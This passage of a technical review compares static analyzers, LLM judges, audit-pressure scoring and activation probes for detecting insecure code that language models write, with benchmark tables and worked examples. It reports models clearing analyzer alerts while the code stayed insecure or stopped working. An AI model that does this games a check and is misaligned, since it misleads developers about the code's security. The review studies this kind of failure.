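The true share of false alarms could be lower than measured. Two software engineers labelled 50 RiskyPy programs to validate the LLM judge, and they agreed on only 33. One considered 30 secure and the other 17. The judge agreed with each engineer slightly more often than they agreed with each other, so it is a reasonable oracle. However, "secure" is evidently not well defined for these tasks. Random label errors would also move precision towards the base rate and make any analyzer look less informative than it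 is.

### A rule that contradicts the task

On BaxBench, much of the result comes from the Semgrep rule against the network setting that the specification requires. The setting appears in a line like this one:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)
```

The address `0.0.0.0` makes the server accept connections from other machines. Semgrep's rule `avoid_app_run_with_bad_host` flags it, which is sensible for a test server on a developer's laptop. On BaxBench, the rule raises a false positive on every correct solution, whether or not the server has an exploitable flaw.

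Human developers usually ignore such alerts, but the models mostly obeyed them. They removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task. Two of the three models never kept the setting. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that a team should filter out alerts that conflict with the specification before they reach the model, because an instruction to use judgment is not enough.

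### Fewer alerts without safer code

The removals happened during an experiment on whether analyzer alerts can help a model write safer code. Lunghi and colleagues tested two methods that interrupt the model whenever Semgrep raises an alert. "Comment" adds Semgrep's message to the code as a comment. "Steering" adds the message to the user's prompt, along with a recommendation written in advance for the rule that raised the alert.

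They compared these with two versions of FDSP, one using Bandit and the other Semgrep. FDSP is an existing method that shows the model a finished program's alerts and asks for repairs until none are left. Testing the four methods on three models gave twelve comparisons with unguided generation on RiskyPy. The share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose significantly in all twelve, by 12 to 48 percentage points, but according to the judge, only two showed a significant gain.

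The results for Steering show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Model | Working, no alerts | Working and secure | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 17.8% → 39.7% | 31.5% → 28.8% | 72.6% → 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.2% → 44.3% | 34.7% → 30.6% | 82.6% → 62.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 10.0% → 57.1% | 52.5% → 64.4% | 96.3% → 82.2% |

Much of the difference comes from programs that were already secure before any guidance. At that point, 52.5% of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs worked and were secure, but only 10.0% worked and had no alerts. So at least 42.5% worked and were secure but still had alerts. Rewriting one of these programs to remove its alerts improves the analyzer-based score but doesn't change the judge-based score.

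Semgrep stopped flagging other programs because they no longer worked. All three models wrote fewer working programs under Steering, and for the two Qwen models this outweighed any gain in security. On BaxBench, Steering cut the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that Semgrep flags from 34.1% to 3.6%, but the share that both worked and withstood the exploits also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%.

In 9 to 12% of the cases in which a rule interrupted the model on RiskyPy, the alert disappeared and the program still worked, but it was still insecure. This doesn't always mean that the model merely hid the flaw, because the program may have had a second one unrelated to the alert.

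Small sample size can't explain most of the disagreement between the two measures. With only 73 tasks, a real improvement could fail to reach significance, but the share of working and secure programs rose in only two of the ten comparisons without a significant gain. It fell in seven and stayed the same in one.

A second analyzer doesn't solve the problem either. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues had two small models repair their own programs in response to Bandit's alerts, and used Semgrep as an independent check. The share of programs without Semgrep alerts rose from about a third to about 80%, but the share of working programs roughly halved. Removing a pattern that both tools flag also clears the alerts from both, and Lunghi and colleagues point out that the two have rules for the same common patterns, including `eval`, shell commands and XML parsing.

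Both significant gains on the judge's measure came from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which improved by 13.7 points with FDSP using Bandit and by 11.9 with Steering. The same model improved by 11.0 points when asked to criticise and revise its own code without an analyzer, so much of the benefit may not depend on static analysis. Steering generated 1.7 times as many tokens as unguided generation, compared with 9.8 times for FDSP and 18.3 times for self-criticism. However, it was no faster than FDSP because it runs Semgrep after every line.

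Whether an alert helped also depended on the repair it required. One rule requires replacing Python's standard XML parser with a hardened one, which is a small local change. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Steering turned an insecure program into a working, secure one in 30 of the 99 cases where this rule fired, and broke 2 programs. Removing `eval` from a calculator like the one above is harder because the model has to write code that parses the expression and permits only arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash did this in 21 of 33 cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B did it in 2 of 63 and broke 23.

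### Hand-written test programs

Analyzers have higher reported detection rates on test suites that people wrote or seeded with bugs. According to *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code*, many older evaluations of this kind report rates of around 80% because the planted bugs are easy to spot, usually being small changes to a single instruction.

A newer hand-written benchmark gives much lower figures. Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues (2025), in *CASTLE*, had security experts write 250 short C programs, averaging 42 lines, for 25 CWEs. Each CWE has six programs with one planted vulnerability and four without any. They tested 13 static analyzers, 10 language models and two formal verification tools, which explore a program's possible states and report a concrete run that triggers the flaw. These are some of the results:

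| Tool | Type | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | Static analyzer | 29% | 48% |
| SonarQube | Static analyzer | 29% | 24% |
| Semgrep Code | Static analyzer | 23% | 34% |
| Cppcheck | Static analyzer | 13% | 68% |
| Clang Analyzer | Static analyzer | 9% | 87% |
| ESBMC | Formal verifier | 35% | 62% |
| CBMC | Formal verifier | 12% | 100% |
| GPT-o3 Mini | Language model | 78% | 63% |
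| GPT-4o | Language model | 76% | 54% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Language model | 90% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | 51% | 20% |

These precision figures are calculated per alert, so they aren't comparable with the per-program figures in the earlier tables. The analyzers Splint and CodeThreat each raised over 1,000 false alerts on 250 programs. The counts of detected and missed vulnerabilities don't always add up to the 150 that the experts planted, so differences of a few points are unreliable, but the gap between the best language models and every analyzer is far larger.

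Short programs with at most one flaw suit language models well. When Dubniczky and colleagues merged several harmless programs into one of more than 400 lines, the models tended to report nonexistent flaws, and most couldn't reliably detect one vulnerability hidden in it. Conventional analyzers handle large projects more easily. The prompt may also have encouraged the models to report more flaws, since it awarded five points for each vulnerability found and deducted only one for a false alarm. CASTLE shows that analyzers can miss most flaws even in tiny programs that experts wrote to contain them, so their low recall isn't limited to generated code.

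### The case for analyzers

The same analyzer version with the same rules gives the same alerts for the same code every time, which makes it suitable for a check that blocks a release. An LLM judge can change its verdict between runs, although on CASTLE the language models' results varied by less than 3%. However, an analyzer that misses a flaw will keep missing it until someone changes the rules.

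An alert identifies a line and a rule, so a developer can check it quickly. A team can also switch off individual rules. After seeing the alerts on BaxBench, for example, an engineer could switch off `avoid_app_run_with_bad_host` for servers that run in containers and keep the other 224 rules in the set. A probe's score or a judge's plain "Yes" isn't tied to a rule that a team could switch off.

Analyzers need no labelled training data and take very little time and compute to run. In the study by Pourleyli and colleagues, Bandit and Semgrep took 77 seconds for all 1,355 samples. Searching the 654 remaining files for candidate flaws with a language model, at five runs per file, took ten and a half hours and 24.6 million tokens. Verifying the candidates by exploit took another 18 hours.

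Nearly all these results also come from general-purpose rules not adapted to the code. Dubniczky and colleagues cite an earlier study in which standard analyzers detected 11 to 27% of vulnerabilities, and adding Semgrep rules raised detection to 45%. A team whose coding assistant keeps making the same mistake can write a rule to catch it, provided the mistake leaves a recognisable pattern in the code. Lunghi and colleagues left CodeQL out of their experiment because it is too slow to run after every line. Its data-flow analysis might have produced fewer false alarms on RiskyPy, where the secure and insecure programs often contain the same calls but differ in the data that reaches them.

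## LLM judges on generated code

Static analyzers do badly when the flaw is a missing step, such as a password hash without a salt. An LLM judge could catch such a flaw because it doesn't depend on rules. In a large test on generated code by Rahman and colleagues, LLM judges were fairly good at choosing the safer of several programs for the same task, but much worse at flagging a vulnerability in a single program.

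Eleven open-weight models and GPT-4.1-mini each wrote six programs per task. The study gives the total as 63,684 programs in its abstract and 64,137 in its methods section. Of the larger total, 38,774 programs passed their functional tests, and 14,495 of those (37%) failed a security test. The reviewing model's input included the task and the code, but not the tests.

### Audit pressure, step by step

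Audit pressure, the score behind the SPLASH method, is the drop in a token's log-probability when a reviewing model's instructions change from a style review to a security review. Both sets of instructions tell the model to output the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing. The software feeds the model the program's own tokens one at a time and records the probability it assigns to each, without having it generate any code.

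These invented numbers show part of the fourth line of `find_user`, where the string ends and the concatenation begins:

| Token | Probability under style review | Probability under security review | Audit pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| `'"` | 0.60 | 0.06 | 2.30 |
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| `username` | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.02, set to 0 |

The pressure on the first token is ln 0.60 − ln 0.06 = 2.30. Under the security instruction, a question mark is more likely there. Once the program's own token has started the concatenation, the next tokens are probable under both instructions, so the pressure is concentrated where a fix would start. If a check is missing, the pressure falls on the statement that should follow the check, which in the tar example is `tar.extractall(dest_path)`.

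The values for the three tokens add up to 2.36. Under the paper's assumptions, this corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−2.36) = 0.91 that a security fix would begin in this statement. The main assumption is that a security review prompts every edit that a style review would, plus some independent security edits. Negative values like the one for `username` contradict this assumption, so the score is safer to use for ranking than as a probability.

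A program's score is its highest statement total. Summing over the whole program would penalise length, because negative differences are set to zero while small positive ones from noise accumulate. If the noise on each token has a standard deviation of 0.05, it adds about 0.02 per token on average. An extra 100 tokens of checks would then raise a secure program's score by about 2 points, nearly as much as the flaw in the example adds.

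DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B wrote the original version of the `eval` calculator shown earlier. Under the security instruction, the reviewing model assigned a 74% probability to a safer continuation after `eval` and less than 1% to the token actually in the program. Under the style instruction, it assigned that token 51%, so the token's audit pressure is at least 3.9.

### Choosing the safer program

A developer can ask a model for several solutions and keep the one that looks safest. Rahman and colleagues measure how often each method picks a secure program from a pool of working programs, some secure and some insecure. The main reviewer is Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Across 1,305 such pools from the open-weight models, the audit pressure method picked a secure program 74.3% of the time, compared with about 54% for a random choice.

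The same reviewer's yes/no probability reached 74.2% with one pass instead of two. On the 30% of tasks the researchers set aside while designing the method, it scored slightly higher than the contrast between two reviews, at 72% against 71%. Contrasting two reviews therefore adds almost nothing when the goal is to choose a program.

They also ran GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge to identify vulnerable lines in a random sample of 148 tasks and six generators. The table compares the methods on that sample. Its last column shows results at a 12% false positive rate, the same as the analyzers' rate.

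| Method | Picks a secure program | Puts a vulnerable line first | Insecure programs flagged at a 12% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 53% | 8% | 12% |
| Generator's uncertainty | 52% | 5% | – |
| Static analyzers | 55% | – | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 68% | 70% | 21% |
| Yes/no probability, 32B reviewer | 75% | – | 27% |
| Audit pressure, generator reviews itself | 70% | 57% | – |
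| Audit pressure, 32B reviewer | 77% | 54% | 32% |
| Audit pressure and analyzers together | – | – | 37% |

According to the paper's abstract, SPLASH chooses better than a frontier judge. The comparison used 120 pools, and the 95% intervals overlap (69 to 83% for audit pressure and 63 to 74% for the judge). The difference may be real, but this sample doesn't establish it.

The comparison also changes both the model and the way its answer is read. A judge that only names lines gives no graded score, so candidates can tie. The judge's interval is narrower than 120 separate successes and failures would produce, which suggests that ties were common and counted as partial successes. GPT-5.6 Sol might do better if it compared the candidates side by side or gave each a probability, but the study tested neither.

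Only a capable model can review its own code effectively. Using audit pressure to choose, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B picked a secure program from its own pools 50% of the time, below the 56% expected by chance, while the 32B reviewer did so 84% of the time on the same pools. Removing the 32B model's own programs from the data left the result unchanged, so favouring its own code does not explain it.

### Confident and repeated mistakes

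The generator's uncertainty is the average of −log p over the tokens it wrote, where p is the probability it gave each token. Hallucination detectors for ordinary text often rely on this kind of signal, because a model that invents a fact tends to spread its probability over several alternatives. Uncertainty detected insecure code poorly, with an AUROC of 0.61 across all the programs and 0.47 on CWEval, slightly worse than chance.

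Models often write insecure code with low uncertainty. In the calculator example, DeepSeek-Coder's uncertainty peaked on the list of blocked words, not on `eval`. Rahman and colleagues also prove that when a model chooses a token with almost no randomness, the token adds almost no information about whether the finished program is secure beyond what the preceding text already provides. If a model writes the same unsalted hash every time, its samples include no salted hash to learn the difference from. The proof covers only samples from a single prompt, so it doesn't rule out a probe that compares activations across prompts.

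The same consistency makes choosing among candidates less useful. For 86% of the insecure working programs, the other working samples from the same model, task and temperature were insecure too. Of the 9,889 pools of six candidates, one for each pairing of 11 models and 899 tasks, only 13% contained both a secure and an insecure working program. In the other pools, even a perfect judge could not improve security by choosing a different working program. A developer would need a warning when no candidate is good enough, which requires a threshold.

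### One threshold for all tasks

The last column of the table shows the share of insecure programs each method catches when its threshold is set to give a 12% false positive rate. The best single method catches about a third, and the frontier judge catches a fifth. Random flagging would catch 12%.

The task explains 57% of the variance in whether a working program is insecure, while the generator explains 6%, so a detector can get a good AUROC just by recognising risky tasks. Knowing only the task's CWE gives an AUROC of 0.77, and any pooled result should have to beat that baseline.

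If a judge's scores rise with the apparent riskiness of the task, a single threshold is a poor way to detect vulnerable programs. Suppose a judge scores programs for an authentication task between 0.7 and 0.9 and programs for a file-listing task between 0.1 and 0.3, with the insecure programs at the top of each range. The judge ranks the programs within each task perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 flags every authentication program and no file-listing program. A separate threshold for each task would solve this, but setting one requires labelled programs for that task, which a developer with a new task doesn't have.

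In some cases, the score tends to rate secure code as more likely to be vulnerable than code that is actually vulnerable. For CWE-347, which covers failures to verify a cryptographic signature, audit pressure had an AUROC of 0.18 across tasks and the yes/no probability had one of 0.09. Within individual tasks, audit pressure still did better than chance for 16 of the 17 weakness types with enough data.

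The tests are part of the problem. For CWE-770, which covers missing limits on resource use, 98% of the tasks test for a limit that the prompt never states. A judge can't infer from the code that a list should hold at most 100 items, for example. The yes/no probability scored 0.16 on these tasks, but this is little evidence of how well the judge would do given the real requirements.

### Finding the vulnerable line

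GPT-5.6 Sol was better than audit pressure at locating flaws. It ranked a vulnerable statement first in 70% of 398 insecure programs and in its top three in 95%, compared with 54% and 80% for audit pressure. The judge cost $7.30 per 1,000 programs, while SPLASH took 20 to 35 minutes per 1,000 on one consumer graphics card.

The labels over-represent flaws that are easy to locate. Rahman and colleagues count a statement in generated code as vulnerable only if the program failed its security test and an analyzer raised an alert of the right type on that statement. This rule excludes programs without such an alert, including many with a missing check, so the 70% and 54% figures don't apply to insecure code in general.

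A second test uses 808 pairs of insecure and secure reference solutions instead of the analyzers. In 77% of cases, the line that audit pressure ranked first was one that the fix changes, but these programs are short, and a random choice would have been right in 27%. On generated programs, the rate fell from 98% for programs with three to six statements to 29% for those with 36 or more. It was 24% for GPT-4.1-mini's insecure programs, so the method may help less with code from the closed models that many developers use.

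### When reviewers disagree about the labels

The security tests in that study at least apply the same standard to every program, but the standard is uncertain on RiskyPy, where GPT-5.1 supplies the labels. Lunghi and colleagues told both the judge and two experienced software engineers that a program is secure if it contains no vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task.

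On the 50 validation programs mentioned earlier, the judge agreed with one engineer 74% of the time and with the other 72%. The engineers agreed with each other only 66% of the time, a Cohen's kappa of 0.36. Their counts imply the following table:

| | Second engineer: secure | Second engineer: insecure |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer: secure | 15 | 15 |
| First engineer: insecure | 2 | 18 |

In 15 of the 17 disagreements, the first engineer accepted the program and the second rejected it. Careless mistakes should go in both directions, so the second engineer was simply stricter. The judge's verdict matched the first engineer's in nine of the 17 cases and the second's in eight. Where the engineers agreed, it matched theirs on 28 of 33 programs.

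Because the two engineers differ in strictness, a detector's score depends heavily on who labels the code. A detector that reproduced the stricter engineer's verdicts exactly would have a recall of 90%, a precision of 55% and a false positive rate of 50% when scored against the other engineer's labels. The analyzers' precision on RiskyPy is similar, between 48 and 61%. Some of their apparent false alarms may be programs that a strict reviewer would also reject.

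The engineers had to decide whether a program contained any exploitable vulnerability, while Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named weakness per program and reached a kappa of 0.94. A narrower question probably gives more consistent labels, but the programs and reviewers also differed, which may explain part of the gap in agreement.

With only 50 programs, these percentages are imprecise. A lead of a few points in accuracy on RiskyPy doesn't show that a detector is better, because its strictness may just happen to match the judge's.

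### Filtering analyzer alerts

A team can also keep its analyzer and use a language model to discard false alarms. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested this on existing Java and C/C++ code, not on programs written by language models. Their main dataset is the OWASP Benchmark, a suite of 2,740 small Java web programs with built-in labels. This is a simplified version of one of its secure programs, where `param` comes from the visitor:

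```java
map.put("keyA", "a_Value");
map.put("keyB", param);
String bar = (String) map.get("keyA");
Runtime.getRuntime().exec("echo " + bar);
```

The program reads `keyA`, so the command contains only the fixed text `a_Value`. CodeQL and Semgrep still report command injection because they don't track which value belongs to which key. Of the suite's 1,325 secure programs, 1,303 were flagged by at least one of four analyzers.

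Xiong and Zhang gave the alerts to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat, either in a single prompt or through an agent that can open other files and run commands. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent, reduced the share of secure programs flagged from 98.3% to 6.3%. With a single prompt, the same model left 23.0% flagged. DeepSeek did slightly better without an agent, partly because its agent began reporting problems unrelated to the alert.

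The best combination also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real vulnerabilities, or 22%. On this suite, where about half the programs are vulnerable, filtering would raise precision from about 50% to 93% and cut recall to 78%. The losses were concentrated in a few weakness types. The agent dismissed at most 2.4% of the flaws of each type for SQL injection, command injection and cross-site scripting, but 77% of weak encryption flaws and 85% of weak hashing flaws. It tended to treat weak cryptography as poor practice rather than a vulnerability, as the more lenient RiskyPy engineer may also have done. A team could let the filter decide which injection alerts to discard and have a person review the cryptography alerts.

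The results on real projects are based on much smaller samples. For Java, the researchers drew 50 CodeQL alerts, and one author labelled 48 of them by hand. GPT-5 with the agent OpenHands identified 93.3% of the false alarms, the paper's headline figure, but also dismissed two thirds of the real vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands identified 68% of the false alarms and dismissed about a tenth of the real vulnerabilities.

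Two raters labelled 50 C/C++ alerts from projects whose fixes came after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. They agreed on 43 before discussing the rest. With SWE-agent, the model identified 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of the 28 valid alerts. With a single prompt, it identified only eight of the false alarms, even when the prompt included every file the agent had opened.

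The gap is large, but many of the alerts were not about vulnerabilities. When the researchers limited the agent to one turn, it lost 14 correct answers, 12 of them on alerts from a CodeQL rule for unused variables. An agent can settle such an alert by searching the file for later uses of the variable, without making any judgement about security.

A filter can only remove alerts, so it can't find vulnerabilities the analyzer missed. Semgrep caught 54% of the vulnerable programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's GPT-4o corpus. If a filter dismissed 22% of those correct alerts, recall would fall to 42%, though this is only an illustration that combines figures from two unrelated experiments. On SecEvalPlus, analyzers flagged about one in twenty insecure programs, so a filter would review very few of them.

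### Replacing the analyzer

Yohn, Flancher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* that such agents are not yet suitable replacements. They ran Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on a laptop to check three existing open-source Python projects with about 100,000 lines of code. A program passed each file to the model with a fixed prompt asking for any security problems.

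The reference labels were Bandit's alerts of medium or high severity, so "recall" here means agreement with Bandit, and no model could outscore Bandit. A model got no credit for finding a flaw that Bandit missed, and it lost credit for ignoring one of Bandit's false alarms.

There were also few alerts to find. Bandit raised four in one project, 37 in another and none in the third. The highest recall, 25%, came from finding one alert out of four. For the project without alerts, recall is undefined, but the paper's table lists it as zero.

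Yohn and colleagues checked the models' additional findings by hand and counted those based on a clear misunderstanding of the code. Their share is 14 to 89% in the paper's table but 49 to 90% in its text. The remaining findings could still be wrong, and nobody tried to exploit any of the reported flaws. The researchers noted several plausible flaws that Bandit had missed, including a possible path traversal, but their study design had no way to credit them.

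The reported practical problems don't depend on Bandit's labels. The models often gave line numbers or file names that don't exist, so a person had to check each finding. A scan took one to four hours per project, compared with less than a minute for Bandit. These are good reasons not to use this set-up, but they don't show that language models in general detect fewer vulnerabilities than analyzers. On CASTLE's short C programs, the stronger models detected far more.

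### Sensitivity to small edits

Renaming a variable doesn't make a program safer, so it shouldn't change a judge's verdict. Ullah and colleagues reported in 2024 that such trivial edits could flip the verdicts of models available then. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found the same weakness in newer models. Renaming and fake sanitization, which makes code appear to clean its input, misled every detector in the study. A detector's accuracy on unmodified code was a poor predictor of how well it withstood these edits.

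The newest test is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find a vulnerability in a C or C++ project and produce an input that triggers it. They then changed the code without altering the program's behaviour or removing the vulnerability, which they confirmed by running the project's tests and a known triggering input.

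GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 63.3% of attempts on the original code. Synthetic obfuscations, such as renaming variables and inserting code that never runs, reduced its success rate to 49.7% on average. Ordinary refactoring, such as moving repeated code into a helper function, reduced it to 36.8%. Quadrupling the computing budget did not close the gap.

In most failures, the agent submitted an input that triggered nothing. In the networking library Mongoose, it found a flaw in one version but missed it in the next, after a developer had moved two function calls into separate files. This one example could be chance, since the agent also failed in more than a third of its attempts on unmodified code. The averages are stronger evidence, although Zhu and colleagues included only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved in their original form. That selection may favour the original wording of the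 code and make the drop look larger than it would be on other tasks.

Across six combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. A few edits raised the rate, including one type of change that took Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.7% to 26.7%. These results come from whole projects and working attacks, so they don't measure how often a judge would change its verdict on a short function. They suggest that a judge's benchmark score depends partly on how the code happens to be written.

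Some of these edits don't affect a pattern rule. Bandit's B608 would raise the same alert on `find_user` if someone renamed `username` to `x`, because it checks only how the program builds the SQL string. Refactoring can still prevent the alert. If one helper function returned the start of the query and another added the name, no single expression would both look like SQL and contain a concatenation.

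## Predicting insecure code before and during generation

An LLM judge can start only once a program exists, and by then a coding agent may already have run it. An earlier warning would let a developer reword the prompt, or let a monitor interrupt the model halfway through a function. Probes that read the model's activations at the end of the prompt could give the earliest warning. These probes reached a mean AUROC of about 0.70 in the main study of them, by Sternfeld and colleagues, but only on slightly altered versions of their training prompts.

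Predicting insecure code from activations grew out of work on functional correctness. Sternfeld and colleagues extend OPENIA, a 2025 method by Bui and colleagues that uses the last token's activation to predict whether a model's code will pass its tests. The same approach can work across different tasks. Di Cicco trained a probe on a small Qwen3 model's activations at the end of the prompt, using 444 programming problems, and reached an AUROC of 0.88 on held-out data (*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, 2026). Prompt length alone gave 0.66, and removing the linear effect of length from the activations lowered the probe's AUROC only to 0.84.

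### One typo and a missing check

Sternfeld and colleagues changed one token at a time in the prompts from CWEval, which average between 100 and 146 tokens depending on the model and language. They replaced one character with a random letter, replaced three characters, or swapped the whole token for a similar one. Six variants of each kind make 18 mutations per token, or 1,836 for a prompt of 102 tokens. CodeLlama 70B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and Qwen3-Coder 30B then wrote a program for each mutated prompt in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. They ran at temperature 0, so they always took the most probable next token. CWEval's tests checked whether each program worked and was secure.

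One of the prompts asks for the tar function from the first section, which should return True if the extraction succeeds and otherwise False. For the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder wrote the secure version. In condensed form, its check looks like this:

```python
base = os.path.abspath(dest_path)
for entry in tar.getmembers():
    full = os.path.abspath(os.path.join(dest_path, entry.name))
    if os.path.commonprefix([base, full]) != base:
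        raise Exception("unsafe path")
tar.extractall(dest_path)
```

The mutation changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV". This typo is unrelated to security, but DeepSeek-Coder then left out the path check. The new function checks only that the archive and the destination folder exist, then unpacks everything, even an entry such as `../../etc/passwd`.

The version labelled secure also has a flaw, because `commonprefix` compares characters and ignores where folder names end. If the destination is `/srv/data`, an entry that resolves to `/srv/data-old/x` passes the check.

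In another case, changing three characters in the word "path" led Qwen3-Coder to paste user input into a shell command instead of safely passing it as a separate argument, as it had before. Some mutations helped, such as altering the words "user ID" in one prompt, which made the same model add a check for letters and digits that it had previously left out. Overall, the mutations did more harm than good, and those in the middle of the prompt did the most harm.

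The prompt-end probe for the tar task reads layer 25 of DeepSeek-Coder's 62 layers. Sternfeld and colleagues labeled each of the 1,836 mutated prompts by whether the resulting program both worked and was secure, then trained the probe on 80% of them (about 1,470) and tested it on the other 20% (about 370). They repeated this for each combination of model, language and weakness in which at least 10% of the mutations changed the label.

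In cross-validation, logistic regression performed best for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. For Qwen3-Coder, the five best configurations were all two-layer networks, so some of the signal in that model may be nonlinear. The choice of which layer to probe made little difference.

### What the AUROC of 0.70 measures

The tar probe is trained and tested on versions of the same tar prompt with different typos. It therefore can't succeed just by recognising risky tasks, but the result is also no evidence that it would work on a new task. A team would need well over a thousand labelled programs to build a probe for one prompt, and if it already had the tests that produced those labels, it could run them on the next program instead.

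The split also puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. Of the 18 mutations of a given token, about 14 end up in the training set and four in the test set. A lookup table could therefore predict labels without a language model, by giving each test prompt the failure rate of the training mutations at the same position. It should do well at the few positions where at least 70% of the mutations changed the label, and worse at most positions, where only a few did. Sternfeld and colleagues report neither this baseline nor a classifier based on the prompt's text, so it is unclear how much of the 0.70 depends on the model's activations.

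The main label also counts broken programs as failures. On the original prompts, they made up about 28% of DeepSeek-Coder's failures in Python and 75% in Go.

The separate probes for working code allow a rough comparison:

| Weakness | AUROC for "works and is secure" | AUROC for "works" |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 0.830 | 0.713 |
| SQL injection | 0.780 | 0.758 |
| Broken encryption (AES) | 0.761 | 0.759 |
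| Insecure temporary file | 0.690 | 0.632 |
| Weak encryption key (RSA) | 0.684 | 0.679 |
| Weak signature key (DSA) | 0.584 | 0.611 |

For command injection, the probe predicts the combined label much better than it predicts working code, which suggests that the activations also contain information about security. For AES and RSA, the two results are almost the same. The comparison is only approximate, since the 10% rule can select different models and languages for the two labels. Training and scoring the probes only on prompts that lead to working programs would be a cleaner test, but the study does not include it.

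### Structural choices and single-token choices

The AUROC ranged from 0.584 for weak DSA keys to 0.857 for resource exhaustion. Sternfeld and colleagues divided 18 weaknesses into two groups of nine according to the usual fix. Input-handling flaws, such as SQL injection and path traversal, need a check or a conversion between the untrusted input and the dangerous operation. Insecure defaults, such as a short key or a predictable salt, need a safer value in an otherwise unchanged call. The mean AUROC was 0.753 for input-handling flaws and 0.674 for insecure defaults (one-sided rank test, p = 0.009).

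They attribute this to the model planning a function's overall structure before it starts writing. Checking every path in an archive takes a loop and an extra condition, so the activation at the end of the prompt may already reflect that plan. Choosing between a 1024-bit and a 2048-bit key changes only one number, which may depend mainly on the model's state when it reaches that position.

Two exceptions fit this explanation. Broken AES encryption has the highest AUROC among the insecure defaults (0.761), and fixing it means rewriting several statements. XPath injection, in which user input alters a query over an XML document, has the lowest AUROC among the input-handling flaws (0.640), and fixing it changes only the query string and its arguments.

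The evidence is still weak. The paper groups the weaknesses by hand and introduces the groups while describing which weaknesses scored high and low. If the scores influenced the grouping, the p-value is too small. The difference also appears when the probes predict only whether the code works, with means of 0.731 and 0.675 (p = 0.031). Typos may affect input-handling tasks in a more regular way, whether or not the model plans a security check early.

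At temperature 0, the prompt almost completely determines the program. When Sternfeld and colleagues generated three programs for each original prompt, the test results differed in only 2 of 324 cases. So the key length is already determined when the prompt ends, even if the probe can't predict it from a single vector. The missing information may be in the activations of earlier prompt tokens, which the model also uses while writing. A probe that pools activations across the whole prompt could test this.

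As a different test, Sternfeld and colleagues propose repeating the probing while the model writes the code. If they are right, the AUROC for insecure defaults should rise during generation and the AUROC for input-handling flaws should stay about the same. They leave this experiment to future work.

### The limit set by sampling

Above temperature 0, a model samples each token from a probability distribution, so one prompt can produce a secure program on one run and an insecure one on the next. A prompt-end probe gives both programs the same score, which limits its AUROC however much training data it has.

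Suppose that half the prompts are risky and yield insecure code 80% of the time, while the other half are safer and yield it 20% of the time. The most a detector can learn from a prompt is which kind it is. Half of all programs are insecure, and 80% of those come from risky prompts (0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5). Of the secure programs, 20% come from risky prompts. Now draw one insecure and one secure program at random:

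- With probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the insecure program comes from a risky prompt and the secure one from a safer prompt. The detector ranks them correctly.
- With probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, both come from the same kind of prompt. The detector can only guess, so this counts half.
- With probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, the insecure program comes from a safer prompt and the secure one from a risky prompt. The detector ranks them incorrectly.

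The best possible AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Giving different scores to two risky prompts wouldn't help, because both have the same chance of producing insecure code.

The general formula uses the insecurity rates q and q′ of two prompts drawn at random, and the average rate m:

maximum AUROC = ½ + E|q − q′| / (4m(1 − m)).

In the example, the rates of two prompts differ by 0.6 half the time, so E|q − q′| is 0.3. With m = 0.5, the formula again gives a ceiling of 0.80. If the rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ceiling would be 0.83. The ceiling reaches 1 when each prompt gives the same result every time it is run, and falls to 0.5 when all prompts have the same rate.

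In the example, a detector that reaches the ceiling identifies every risky prompt, which is all a developer needs to decide which prompts to reword. But it can't identify which of several programs generated from the same prompt are insecure.

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, use a score that behaves like this ideal detector. They generate 20 programs per task and use the share that pass the security tests as the model's confidence in each program. On average the score is exactly right for every task, but they note that it can't distinguish between the 20 programs because they all get the same value.

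The ceiling depends in practice on how consistently a model succeeds or fails on a given task. Wendlinger and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on CWEval at a temperature of 0.4. Only 13.6% of the programs were both working and secure, but 30.6% of the tasks produced at least one such program in ten attempts. These figures would be equal if the model always succeeded or always failed on each task. Instead, it succeeded about 44% of the time on average on the tasks where it succeeded at least once. If its success rate were the same on all of those tasks and zero on the rest, the ceiling would be about 0.90. Differences in success rate among those tasks would raise the ceiling.

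Sampling therefore does little to reduce a prompt-end probe's performance when it compares different tasks. It also doesn't explain the AUROC of 0.70 in the study by Sternfeld and colleagues, because they ran their probes at temperature 0. When they repeated the mutation experiment at 0.8, typos still affected the code's security, but the study reports no probe results at that temperature.

### Reading activations while the model writes

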